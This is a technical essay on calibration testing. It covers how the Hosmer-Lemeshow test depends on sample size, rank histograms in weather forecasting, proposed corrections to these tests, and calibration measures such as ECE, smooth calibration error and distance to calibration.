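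With 8 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.0024 corresponds to a statistic of about 24, which is 16 more than expected. A one-point error in 471 patients would add about 0.4. The study's methods section says that p > 0.05 indicates good calibration and that the interpretation would take the test's sensitivity to sample size into account. The study then counted the passing result in the model's favour and explained away the failing one, so no result could have counted against the model.

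### Rank histograms in weather forecasting

Meteorologists use a chi-square test on ensembles, which are sets of forecasts made by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If an ensemble is reliable, the actual temperature is equally likely to fall in any position among the sorted forecasts. With nine forecasts there are ten possible positions, or ranks, and each should occur 10% of the time. A rank histogram counts how often each one occurs. A sloped histogram suggests that the forecasts are biased, a U shape that they are too close together, and a dome that they are too spread out.

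The standard check for flatness is a chi-square test of these counts against equal counts, so it depends on sample size just as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test does. Suppose an ensemble of nine is slightly too narrow, and the two end ranks each occur 11% of the time instead of 10%. The expected statistic reaches the 5% critical value after about 3,200 independent forecasts, or just under nine years of daily ones. A weather service would probably reject this ensemble if it tested a long archive, but not if it tested a single year of data.

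Much of the work on these tests has aimed to detect departures from flatness better. Jolliffe and Primo published a method in 2008 that separates out parts of the chi-square statistic. According to the R Documentation's *TestRankhist*, one part measures slope and another convexity, each with one degree of freedom if the histogram is flat. A significant slope component points to bias, and a significant convexity component points to the wrong spread. The vignette of the R flatness package recommends these tests because the ordinary chi-square test is insensitive to some departures. Wilks (2019) compared the power of the chi-square test with that of a newer reliability index and a newer entropy statistic. These methods help find or describe a departure, but each component of the chi-square statistic still grows with the number of forecasts.

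*On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020) does measure how far the histogram is from a flat one. It ties the number of bins to an "acceptance threshold", which the scientist must choose subjectively.

Another problem with weather data is that successive forecasts are not independent. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that a significance test needs cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. In the example above, 100 weather stations would supply 3,200 forecasts in 32 days, but neighbouring stations have much the same weather. In the extreme case where every forecast and outcome appears ten times in the data, the chi-square statistic is ten times too large. For a perfect ensemble, it would average 90, against a critical value of 16.9.

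Dependent cases, unlike a large sample of independent ones, can lead the test to reject a forecast that has no error at all. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, pointed out that existing flatness tests all assumed independent ranks, and developed tests that allow for correlation over time. Hamill also showed that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram, so passing a flatness test does not establish that a forecast is reliable.

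Forecasters also turn ensembles into probabilities. If three of ten forecasts exceed 10 mm of rain, the stated chance of more than 10 mm is 30%. Forecasters then plot observed frequencies against these probabilities in a reliability diagram, the meteorologists' name for a calibration plot. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) still uses the chi-square test for rank histograms, and notes that even a perfect ensemble may give unreliable probabilities if it is too small.

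A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of an event's probability. If all true probabilities are equally common, an event that none of 10 forecasts predicts still happens about 8% of the time, and one that none of 50 predicts happens about 2% of the time. A large enough archive would show this error even if the weather model had no flaws.

### Markets and language models

Recent studies of language-model forecasts mostly have the opposite problem of too few resolved questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions, with between one and four questions in some categories. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) used 150 questions. Both measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between predicted and observed frequencies. By the rule of thumb from the running example, the Hosmer-Lemeshow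 test would have about an even chance of detecting a uniform error of 6 points with 300 questions, or 8 points with 150.

Even 100 questions can yield very little information if the event is rare. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how confident it was of solving 100 open mathematical conjectures, then had it try. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after the study removed those that had already been solved or were badly stated. The true success rate on such problems could plausibly be from 5% to 19%, so the study can detect only large errors in the model's average confidence.

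*Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared prices on the prediction market Polymarket with outcomes in 160 markets priced at 55% or below. The prices implied 60 events, but 50 occurred, about 1.7 standard deviations fewer. The 95% interval for the average error in the prices runs from 13 percentage points too high to 1 point too low.

The largest gap was in the 20% to 30% band, where prices implied a 25% chance but the event happened in 12% of 33 markets. The study does not present this as a finding because the band is the most extreme of ten. Even if prices were perfectly calibrated, at least one of the ten bands would fall this far short more than a third of the time.

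Studies can also appear larger than they are. Seven models forecasting the same 100 football matches would produce 700 forecasts but only 100 results. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the probabilities of seven model versions for each match before drawing calibration curves, and found that the curves broadly followed the diagonal, with deviations in several ranges. When it examined the models' stated confidence, it avoided a single pooled correlation, partly because that would treat repeated forecasts of one match as independent. A calibration test on pooled forecasts from many models would also need to account for this dependence.

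### What current guidance recommends

In their guidance for clinical models, Riley and colleagues now advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test and related tests for survival models, because the results depend on arbitrary groups and on sample size. They recommend a calibration curve with three summary measures: the slope, the intercept, and the ratio of observed to expected events. Each should have a confidence interval, for the whole data set and ideally for important subgroups.

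In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues call the test "outdated". They warn that calibration tests often mislead in both small and very large studies. Their main tool is a calibration plot with confidence intervals.

One example of the approach is an evaluation of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women. There were 23% more malignant tumours than predicted, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%. The calibration slope was 0.93, so the spread of the predictions was about right. The calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the predictions were too low almost everywhere.

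Van Calster and colleagues then use net benefit to test whether the model still helps with decisions. Net benefit counts the patients correctly selected for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those treated unnecessarily. For ADNEX, the decision is whether to perform more extensive surgery, and doctors consider risk thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable. At every threshold in that range, using the model had a higher net benefit than giving the extensive operation to all the women or to none. So a clearly miscalibrated model can still be useful, although recalibrating ADNEX brought its calibration curve closer to the diagonal.

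*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. It does not prescribe methods, so it does not forbid the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, but its glossary says that calibration is best assessed with a plot and a smoothed curve. The checklist asks researchers to justify their choice of measures, explain why their sample was large enough, and report performance estimates with confidence intervals.

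The fertility study *Interpretable, internally validated prognostic modelling of cumulative clinical pregnancy* did not rely on a non-significant Hosmer-Lemeshow test alone. It also reported a calibration slope of 0.66, which means that the predictions were too extreme, and recommended recalibrating the model before use.

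## Adjusting the Hosmer-Lemeshow test for sample size

Several statisticians have tried to adjust the Hosmer-Lemeshow test so that its result doesn't depend on the number of cases. Some weaken the test as the sample grows, either by using more groups or by testing fewer cases at a time. Others estimate the size of the misfit and compare it with a fixed limit.

### More groups in larger samples

Stanley Lemeshow, one of the test's inventors, proposed a rule for the number of groups in 2013 with Prabasaj Paul and Michael Pennell. It applies to samples of 1,000 to 25,000 cases, and smaller samples keep the usual ten groups. Lemeshow (2018), in *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models*, gives a formula equivalent to

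$$G = \max\left\{10,\ \min\left[\frac{s}{2},\ 2 + 8\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2\right]\right\}$$

where G is the number of groups, n is the number of cases, and s is the number of events or of non-events, whichever is smaller.

With 10,000 cases, the last term is 2 + 8 × 100 = 802. The running example would have about 4,950 non-events, and half of that is well above 802, so the rule gives 802 groups of 12 or 13 cases. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were events, the rule would give 500 groups, and 500 events would give 250.

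More groups lower the power because each one adds noise. For a calibrated model, the statistic has an average of about G and a standard deviation of about √(2G). A smooth error in the predictions raises the expected statistic by roughly the same amount, λ, whatever the number of groups. λ grows in proportion to n, so the rule increases G in proportion to n² to make the standard deviation grow at the same rate as λ. The table uses λ = 0.00082n, the value for the running example with ten groups.

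| Cases | Groups | Cases per group | λ | Standard deviation, √(2G) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 59 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 202 | 25 | 4.1 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 802 | 12 | 8.2 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 3,202 | 6 | 16.4 | 80 | 0.20 |

The ratio barely changes, so the power stays near its value at 1,000 cases. With λ fixed at 8.2, the power is 45% with ten groups and about 8% with 802 groups.

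The rule breaks down in large samples because the cap of s/2 limits the number of groups. This happens at about 31,000 cases if half are events, and at about 6,000 if a tenth are. Beyond that point the number of groups grows only in proportion to n, so the noise grows with √n and the power rises again. Lemeshow says that the test is again too powerful above 25,000 cases.

Very small groups distort the test even within the stated range. In the running example with 802 groups, the lowest group has an average prediction of about 0.0006 and an expected count of 0.008 events. A single event there adds about 128 to the statistic, while the critical value is only 67 above the statistic's average for a calibrated model. So the test rejects the running example more often than the 8% calculated above, mainly because of a few cases with predictions near zero.

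Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, tested the rule by simulation. They fitted correct models to samples of 20,000 cases and used the rule's number of groups. For a model with strong discrimination, the test rejected 11.7% of the samples instead of 5%. For a model with a narrower range of predictions, it rejected 4.1%. Power could also fall sharply as the sample grew. When the true probabilities followed a somewhat different curve from the logistic one, the test detected this 45% of the time with 2,000 cases but only 6% with 20,000.

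They also applied the rule to a model that predicted death in hospital for 8,873 seriously ill patients. The p-value was 0.000004 with ten groups, 0.02 with 355 groups of 25 patients, and 0.78 with the 631 groups the rule gave. Ebrahim and colleagues recommend groups of about 25 and a critical value from a normal distribution instead of a chi-square. None of these p-values shows whether the model's errors are large enough to affect a patient's care.

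For large data sets, Lemeshow and his colleagues have begun running the test many times with different numbers of groups to see whether the model still fits. For example, an intensive care model developed on 37,913 patients passed with all 28 group counts they tried, from 10 to 1,000, with p-values from 0.058 to 0.83. On 4,212 new patients, it passed with 14 of 15 group counts and failed with 50 groups (p = 0.02). This check guards against an analyst picking a grouping that gives the result they want, but Lemeshow's slides give no rule for how many failures are too many.

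In simulations, Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets*, found that the rule of Paul and colleagues performs poorly for some models. Yu, Xu and Zhu's test adjusts the distribution of the statistic instead of the number of groups. It estimates the distribution's parameter, standardises it, and uses the result to derive a critical value and the power. Standardising makes results from different sample sizes comparable. In the running example, the expected statistic at 100,000 cases is 82 above the average for a calibrated model. Scaled down to 1,000 cases, the excess is 0.82, which is the average excess for a sample of 1,000.

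In their simulations, the adjusted test's power was stable, especially in very large data sets. But if a test has 30% power against some error at every sample size, it will miss that error 70% of the time even with a million cases, so collecting more data won't settle whether the model is good enough.

### Testing smaller samples from the same data

Another way to limit the power is to run the ordinary test on small random subsets of a large data set. Lemeshow reports simulations of this method that he ran with Adam Bartley, Michael Pennell and Gary Phillips. From each simulated data set they drew 100 subsets of 1,000 or 5,000 cases and counted how many gave a p-value below 0.05.

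Even a correct model often had more than five significant subsets, as expected from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. More than ten was uncommon for correct or almost correct models, and more than 20 was common only for badly wrong ones. Tests on subsets smaller than 5,000 did not reliably detect the bad models. The study therefore recommends drawing 100 subsets of 5,000 from data sets of at least 100,000 cases, and concluding that the model fits poorly if more than ten subsets are significant.

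The model in the running example fails under this rule. The test has 22% power at 5,000 cases, so about 22 of the 100 subsets would give a significant result. With subsets of 1,000, only about eight would, and the same model would pass on the same data.

The method also rejected correct models too often when the full data set had fewer than 100,000 cases. A likely reason is that subsets drawn from a small pool share many cases, so a chance excess of events in the full sample shows up in many of them.

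Ebrahim describes a bootstrap version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test that Lai and Liu proposed in 2018. The analyst picks a target sample size and uses resampling to estimate how often the test would reject the model at that size. The procedure then rejects the model with that probability, so two analysts with the same data could reach opposite conclusions by chance. Ebrahim treats an estimated rejection rate below 20% as a sign of acceptable fit and one above 80% as strong evidence against the model. For the running example, the rate would be about 8% at a target of 1,000 cases, 22% at 5,000 and 80% at 20,000. Ebrahim suggests a target between 500 and 1,000 as a compromise between too lenient and too strict a test.

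In *Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*, Connelly and Lalonde used repeated sampling to assess a model of which customers would buy again, on 1,118,829 customer records. They refitted the model to 1,000 random samples of 1,000 customers and 1,000 samples of 25,000. The median p-value was 0.51 for the smaller samples and 0.25 for the larger ones. They judged both sets of p-values close to what a correct model would produce, but a correct model should have a median near 0.5, so the larger samples suggest some misfit. They also considered summarising the results by the median, a trimmed mean or a percentile, but concluded that none yet had a theoretically justified cutoff.

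Subsampling throws away most of the precision of a large data set. In the running example, the standard error of the model's average error is about 0.13 percentage points with 100,000 cases. With a subset of 1,000 it is 1.3 points, which is larger than the error itself. Drawing more subsets gives a better estimate of how often a small study would reject the model, but each test still compares the error with the noise of a small study.

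### A measure of fit that does not grow with the sample

Nattino and colleagues kept all the data and changed the hypothesis. Their measure of misfit, ε, is the square root of the noncentrality parameter divided by the sample size:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{n}} = \sqrt{\text{average of } \frac{e_k^2}{p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

The second form follows from the earlier formula for λ and applies to groups of equal size. It expresses the model's error as a fraction of the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome. In the running example, ε is √0.00082, or 0.029, at any sample size.

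To estimate ε, subtract the degrees of freedom from the observed statistic, replace a negative result with zero, divide by n and take the square root:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\hat{C} - \text{df},\ 0)}{n}}$$

The subtraction removes the part of the statistic that chance alone would produce on average.

The confidence interval comes from the noncentral chi-square distribution. For a central 95% interval, the lower limit for λ is the value at which a statistic at least as large as the observed one has a 2.5% probability. The upper limit is the value at which a statistic at least as small has a 2.5% probability. Dividing both limits by n and taking square roots gives the interval for ε.

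If the statistic in the running example equals its expected value of 92 at 100,000 cases, the estimate of ε is 0.029, with an interval from about 0.022 to 0.035. If the error is the same at every prediction, this is an error of 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points. The sample of 1,000 cases in the worked table had a statistic of 6.42, which is below its 10 degrees of freedom, so the estimate is zero. But the upper limit is about 0.088, or a uniform error of three percentage points, so the passing result at 1,000 cases doesn't rule out a larger error than the one estimated at 100,000.

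The modified test asks whether ε exceeds a limit, ε₀:

$$H_0: \varepsilon \le \varepsilon_0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \varepsilon > \varepsilon_0$$

The adjusted test uses the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic but compares it with a noncentral chi-square distribution with noncentrality ε₀²n, where n is the sample size and ε₀ is the largest miscalibration considered acceptable. The p-value is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution exceeds the observed statistic. Setting ε₀ to zero gives the ordinary test.

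The R documentation page *Modified Hosmer-Lemeshow Test for Large Samples* includes a simulated example with 500,000 cases, in which the fitted model leaves out a negligible interaction between two predictors. The ordinary test rejects this model, but the modified test does not. Nattino and colleagues compared their method with repeated subsampling in simulations and illustrated it with a model of infant deaths after the first month of life, developed on more than 300,000 observations.

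### How strict the default limit is

By default, ε₀ is the value for a model that would get a p-value of exactly 0.05 on the ordinary test with one million cases:

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_{0.95,\ \text{df}} - \text{df}}{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

With 10 degrees of freedom, the limit is √(8.307/1,000,000), or 0.0029. With 8, which applies when the model is tested on the data used to fit it, the limit is 0.0027. In the running example, ε is ten times the limit, so the modified test also rejects that model when the sample is large. With predictions spread as in this example, the limit corresponds to a uniform error of only 0.1 percentage points.

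| Cases | Critical value, ordinary test | Critical value, modified test | Expected statistic, 0.1-point error | Expected statistic, 1-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18.3 | 18.5 | 10.1 | 18.2 |
| 100,000 | 18.3 | 19.8 | 10.8 | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.3 | 32 | 18.2 | 830 |
| 10,000,000 | 18.3 | 126 | 92 | 8,210 |

At 10,000 cases the two tests give nearly identical results, which agrees with Ebrahim's remark that they perform similarly at that size. They differ at a million cases and beyond. With ten million cases, the ordinary test would almost always reject a model that is off by 0.1 points, while the modified test would reject it just under 5% of the time. If the model is off by one point, the modified test becomes more likely to reject it as the sample grows, unlike a test with constant power.

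Ebrahim calls the choice of one million arbitrary. It is unrelated to the harm that a wrong prediction does, and a reference size of 10,000 would have made ε₀ equal to 0.029, just large enough for the test to accept the running example. Choosing a reference size therefore sets the tolerance, and an analyst can instead enter any value of ε₀ directly. Errors in predictions near 0 and 1 still count most, so the default allows a uniform error of about 0.14 percentage points if all predictions are near 50%, but only 0.03 if they are near 1%.

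In *Discussion on “Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models”*, one of the commentaries *Biometrics* published with the paper, Liu and Fernández (2020) extended the method to outcomes with three to five ordered categories, such as a pain scale. They simulated models with a small omitted effect, in samples of 25,000 to a million cases. At a million cases, the ordinary type of test rejected the model in 52% to 72% of the data sets at the 5% level. The modified test never rejected it at any sample size, and they concluded that it seems more conservative for ordered categories than for yes-or-no outcomes.

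A mistake in the calculation is a more likely explanation. With three categories and 25,000 cases, the default limit adds only about 0.26 to the expected statistic, so the two tests should have almost the same rejection rates. Yet at the 10% level the ordinary test rejected 7.5% of the data sets and the modified test rejected none. Liu and Fernández print the noncentrality as ε₀n, but the definition of ε and the R code both give ε₀²n. The printed formula gives about 81 instead of 0.26, and a simulation that used it would never reject. The zero rejection rates are therefore weak evidence about the modified test.

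The modified test still has good fit as its null hypothesis, so a small study can pass it for lack of data. The 1,000 cases in the worked table pass easily, although their upper limit for ε is 30 times the default ε₀. To show that the fit is acceptable, a test needs poor calibration as its null hypothesis.

### Tests based on e-values

A "safe" version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test replaces the p-value with an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the model is calibrated. A calibrated model then gets an e-value of 20 or more in at most 5% of samples, so an analyst can reject calibration at 20. The test fits a non-decreasing curve to the outcomes instead of dividing the cases into groups, so the result no longer depends on where the group boundaries fall. Analysts can also multiply the e-values from successive batches of data, which lets them check the results repeatedly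 without raising the false-alarm rate. But the null hypothesis is still exact calibration, and under any fixed miscalibration the e-value tends to grow without limit as the sample grows. With enough cases, the test would therefore reject the running example too, though it would need more cases than the ordinary test because e-values have less power. When Ebrahim simulated 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases with a slight curved effect missing from the model, the vast majority of the e-values were between 0 and 1, which is no evidence of miscalibration.

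## Measuring how far predictions are from calibrated

Testing whether miscalibration is large enough to matter requires a measure of its size. The ε of Nattino and colleagues is one, but it gives the most weight to errors in predictions near 0 and 1. Machine-learning researchers mostly use measures in units of probability, where an error of one percentage point counts the same whatever the predicted probability.

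### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal:

$$\text{ECE} = E\,\big|\,E(Y \mid P) - P\,\big|$$

In the running example the gap is 0.01 at every prediction, so the ECE is 0.01. Some authors square the gap before averaging, which gives 0.0001.

Most models give almost every case its own prediction, so nobody can observe an event rate for each predicted value. The usual estimate sorts the cases into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed event rate in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. In the worked table of 1,000 cases, the absolute gaps between predicted and observed event counts add up to 29, so the estimate is 0.029, nearly three times the true value.

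Most of that excess is noise. Chance pushes the observed rate above the true rate in some bins and below it in others, but taking absolute values turns both into positive gaps. The table shows the average estimate with ten equal-sized bins for the running example and for a perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of predictions.

| Cases | Exactly calibrated model | Running example |
|---|---|---|
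| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

At 1,000 cases the estimate barely distinguishes the two models. It also depends on the number of bins. For the exactly calibrated model at this sample size, the average estimate is about 0.02 with five bins, 0.03 with ten and 0.1 with a hundred.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. With 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the estimated error was large for a perfectly calibrated model. The bias was largest for such models, and smaller when every bin held the same number of cases.

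The bias can change practical choices. For each of ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used the binned estimate to choose among three recalibration methods, which adjust a finished model's predictions. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. When they used their own estimator, which uses as many bins as it can while the observed rates still rise with the predictions, the choices matched for seven. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also found that the ranking of models depends on which version of ECE the analyst uses.

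Bins can also hide errors, as the groups in the Hosmer-Lemeshow test can, because gaps of opposite sign within a bin cancel. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but adds noise.

### Estimates without bins

The ECE can be written as the average of (outcome − prediction) multiplied by +1 where predictions are too low and by −1 where they are too high. *V-ECE* (2026) uses this to turn the estimate into a classification problem, where an algorithm only has to work out the direction of the error at each prediction. Getting a direction wrong affects the estimate only in proportion to the size of the error there.

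Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, estimate the squared ECE. They sort the cases by prediction, multiply each case's residual (outcome minus prediction) by that of the next case, and average the products. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same calibration gap but independent noise, so the product averages to about the squared gap. On average the method never overestimates the squared ECE, and it doesn't require choosing bins. Small errors are still hard to measure. In the running example, the squared ECE is 0.0001, but with 100,000 cases the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0006.

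No estimator of ECE is accurate for every model. Suppose all predictions are close to 0.5 and no two are the same. In one population, every case is a coin flip. In another, the event is certain for half the cases and impossible for the rest, with the two kinds scattered among the predictions without any pattern. The squared ECE is about 0 in the first population and about 0.25 in the second. But each predicted value appears only once in a sample, so samples from the two populations look the same. Any estimator must therefore be off by at least 0.125 on average in one of the populations, however large the sample, which agrees with Chatterjee and Barber's general bound. They consider such erratic calibration curves rare in practice, because standard classifiers usually produce smooth or steadily rising curves.

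### A tiny change in the predictions can make ECE jump

The second fault would remain even if the ECE were known exactly. In a population with two equally common kinds of case, the event might never happen in the first kind and always happen in the second. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is then perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time.

Now suppose the predictions are 0.501 for the first kind and 0.499 for the second. The event never happens when the prediction is 0.501 and always happens when it is 0.499, so the gap is 0.501 in both groups. Moving every prediction by 0.001 has raised the ECE from 0 to 0.501.

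Binning doesn't solve this. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two predictions and the binned ECE is 0.501. With eleven, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* to argue that ECE is a poor basis for measuring calibration. They point out that a neural network probably gives every individual a slightly different prediction, which could produce a similar situation. But the jump requires very different event rates at almost equal predictions. The calibration curve in the running example is smooth, so the ECE of 0.01 describes the error fairly.

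### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictions

Błasiok and colleagues measure how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. If f(x) is the prediction for case x, the true distance to calibration is

$$d(f) = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} E\,|f(x) - g(x)|$$

where g ranges over all perfectly calibrated sets of predictions for the same population.

Only two sets of predictions are calibrated for the two-case population, one that gives everyone 0.5 and one that gives 0 to the first kind and 1 to the second. The predictions of 0.501 and 0.499 are 0.001 away from the first set and 0.501 away from the second, so the true distance is 0.001. The ECE equals the distance to the second set because it compares each predicted value with that value's own event rate, without merging different values. For the same reason, the ECE is never smaller than the true distance.

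In the running example, adding 0.01 to each prediction makes the model calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. It can't be less, because the average of calibrated predictions must equal the overall event rate, which is 0.01 above the model's average prediction.

Every way of sorting the kinds of case into groups gives a calibrated set of predictions if we predict each group's event rate for every case in it. With ten kinds of case, there are up to 115,975 such sets.

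### Using only predictions and outcomes

Finding the true distance from calibration requires knowing what kinds of case exist, how common they are and how often the event happens in each. Someone validating a model usually has only a list of predictions and outcomes. The ECE, the Brier score and the other standard measures use only that list, so each can be applied in the same way to images, text and patient records.

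Predictions and outcomes do not determine the true distance, though. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half the cases have a prediction of 40%, half have a prediction of 60%, and the event happens in 50% of each half. Two different populations could produce these data.

- Every case is a coin flip. The only calibrated prediction is 50% for everyone, and the true distance is 0.1.
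- Some cases have a certain outcome. One in six of those predicted at 40% always has the event, and the other five have a true risk of 40%. One in six of those predicted at 60% never has it, and the other five have a true risk of 60%. Moving only the certain cases to 50% makes the predictions calibrated, at an average cost of 0.017.

We can't tell which population is the real one from predictions and outcomes alone, however many we collect. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define two more distances. The lower distance to calibration is the smallest true distance that any population with the same predictions and outcomes could have, and the upper distance is the largest.

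In simpler terms, all cases with the same prediction must move to the same new value for the upper distance, but for the lower distance they may move to different values, which may even depend on the outcome.

### Smooth calibration error

The ECE is also the largest value that

$$E\,[\,w(P)\,(Y - P)\,]$$

can take if the weight w may be any function of the prediction with values between −1 and 1. The best choice is the sign used earlier, +1 where predictions are too low and −1 where they are too high. The smooth calibration error is the largest value when the weight must also change slowly, by no more than the difference between the predictions. Predictions of 0.30 and 0.32 can then have weights that differ by at most 0.02. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced the idea in 2008 under the name "weak calibration".

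In the two-case example, half the cases have a residual of −0.501 and half a residual of +0.501. The average weighted residual is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.501 \times [\,w(0.499) - w(0.501)\,]$$

Without the restriction on slope, the weights can be 1 and −1, which gives the ECE of 0.501. With the restriction, they can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is 0.0005.

In the running example, the average residual is +0.01 at every prediction. The best weight is 1 everywhere, which is smooth, so the smooth calibration error is 0.01.

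| Example | ECE | Smooth error | Lower distance | True distance | Upper distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two cases, predictions 0.501 and 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Predictions 40% and 60%, events 50% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.017 or 0.1 | 0.1 |

The measures agree when the error has the same sign over a wide range of predictions. They differ when errors of opposite sign lie close together, because moving the predictions slightly can then cancel the errors.

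### How the smooth error and the lower distance are linked

Błasiok and colleagues proved that the two are always within a factor of two of each other:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{lower distance} \;\le\; \text{smooth error} \;\le\; 2 \times \text{lower distance}$$

In the two-case example, the smooth error is almost exactly half the lower distance, so the constant on the left cannot be improved.

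The right-hand inequality is easier to prove. Suppose moving each prediction v to a new value u makes the predictions calibrated, and the average of |u − v| equals the lower distance. Then the average of w(u)(y − u) is zero for every weight function w. Changing u back to v changes the factor (y − u) by |u − v| and the weight by at most |u − v|. Neither factor exceeds 1 in size, so each of these two changes alters the product by at most |u − v|, and the average of w(v)(y − v) is at most twice the lower distance.

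The original proof of the left-hand inequality used linear programming. In 2026, Gopalan and colleagues found a shorter proof that uses the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average change needed to turn one set of predictions and outcomes into another, where moving a prediction counts as the distance moved and flipping an outcome counts as 1. The proof has three steps.

1. Keep all the predictions, but redraw each outcome so that the event happens with the predicted probability. The new data are perfectly calibrated.
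2. A standard theorem equates the earth mover's distance between the old and new data with the largest difference in the average of any function f(v, y) that changes no faster than the cost of moving. Because only the outcomes have changed, this difference is the average of [f(v, 1) − f(v, 0)] × (y − v). The factor in square brackets is a weight that changes at most twice as fast as the smooth error allows. The distance is therefore at most twice the smooth error.
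3. Flipping outcomes is never cheaper than moving predictions. If all cases with a prediction of 0.40 have an event rate of 0.41, an analyst can flip 1% of the outcomes at a cost of 1 each or move all the predictions by 0.01. Both cost 0.01 per case. So the least earth mover's distance to any calibrated data equals the lower distance.

### Consistent measures

A consistent measure, in the terms of Błasiok and colleagues, is one that stays between two powers of the true distance d:

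$$b\,d^{\,s} \;\le\; \text{measure} \;\le\; a\,d^{\,c}$$

The positive constants a, b, c and s must be the same for all models and populations. The left side keeps the measure from being near zero when the model is far from calibrated, and the right side keeps it small when the model is close to calibrated.

The ECE violates the upper bound because it can be large even when predictions are nearly calibrated, as the two-case example shows. The Brier score violates it too, because it also reflects discrimination and can be as high as 0.25 for a perfectly calibrated model. Binned ECE violates the lower bound because errors can cancel within a bin, making it small even when predictions are far from calibrated.

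The smooth error is consistent. Combining its link to the lower distance with another result of Błasiok and colleagues, that the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower, gives

$$\frac{d^2}{32} \;\le\; \text{smooth error} \;\le\; 2d$$

The square on the left is unavoidable. If the predictions in the example are 50% − e and 50% + e instead of 40% and 60%, then for any small e the upper distance is e and the lower distance is about 2e². Any measure that uses only predictions and outcomes has the same value in both populations, so it cannot track the true distance more closely than this.

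The left-hand side gives a very weak guarantee for errors of practical size. A smooth error of 0.01 only implies that the true distance is below 0.57. At that smooth error, the true distance can be 0.1, as in the 40% and 60% example, or 0.01, as in the running example. The bound on the lower distance is much tighter, at 0.02.

Błasiok and colleagues identify two other consistent measures. One is the square root of the average product of residuals over all pairs, with more weight on pairs whose predictions are similar. The weight must fall off exponentially with the distance between the predictions, since the more familiar bell-shaped weight does not give a consistent measure. The other is the binned ECE plus the average bin width, using the bins that make this sum smallest.

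The second measure corrects for binning by adding the average bin width to the true binned ECE. For any set of bins, this sum is an upper limit on the distance to calibration. In the running example, ten bins of width 0.1 give a limit of 0.11, which is too high to show that the error is within two points. A hundred bins give 0.02, but each bin needs many cases to keep the noise down.

### Computing the true and upper distances

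Two papers from March 2026 show that the smooth error has no easy replacement. Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing the true distance exactly is NP-hard even for someone who knows the whole population, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

Computing the distance exactly is hard because it requires choosing which cases to move. Suppose the smallest change in predictions that calibrates a model involves moving exactly 3% of the population from one prediction to another, and the available groups of cases vary in size. Finding groups that add up to exactly 3% is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. Exact computation is feasible when all kinds of case are equally common and the outcome for each kind is certain.

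Qiao also gives an approximation method whose running time is polynomial in the number of kinds of case for any fixed error tolerance. But the exponent grows in proportion to 1/tolerance, so an approximation to within one percentage point would probably take too long to compute for a realistic population.

When estimating the true distance from a sample, it is harder to avoid an estimate that is too low than one that is too high. On the order of 1/a³ cases are enough to keep the estimate from exceeding the true distance by more than a margin a, and Qiao shows that this estimator needs that many. For a margin of one percentage point, that is on the order of a million cases. The number does not depend on how many kinds of case there are, because a nearby calibrated set of predictions in the population is still nearly calibrated in the sample.

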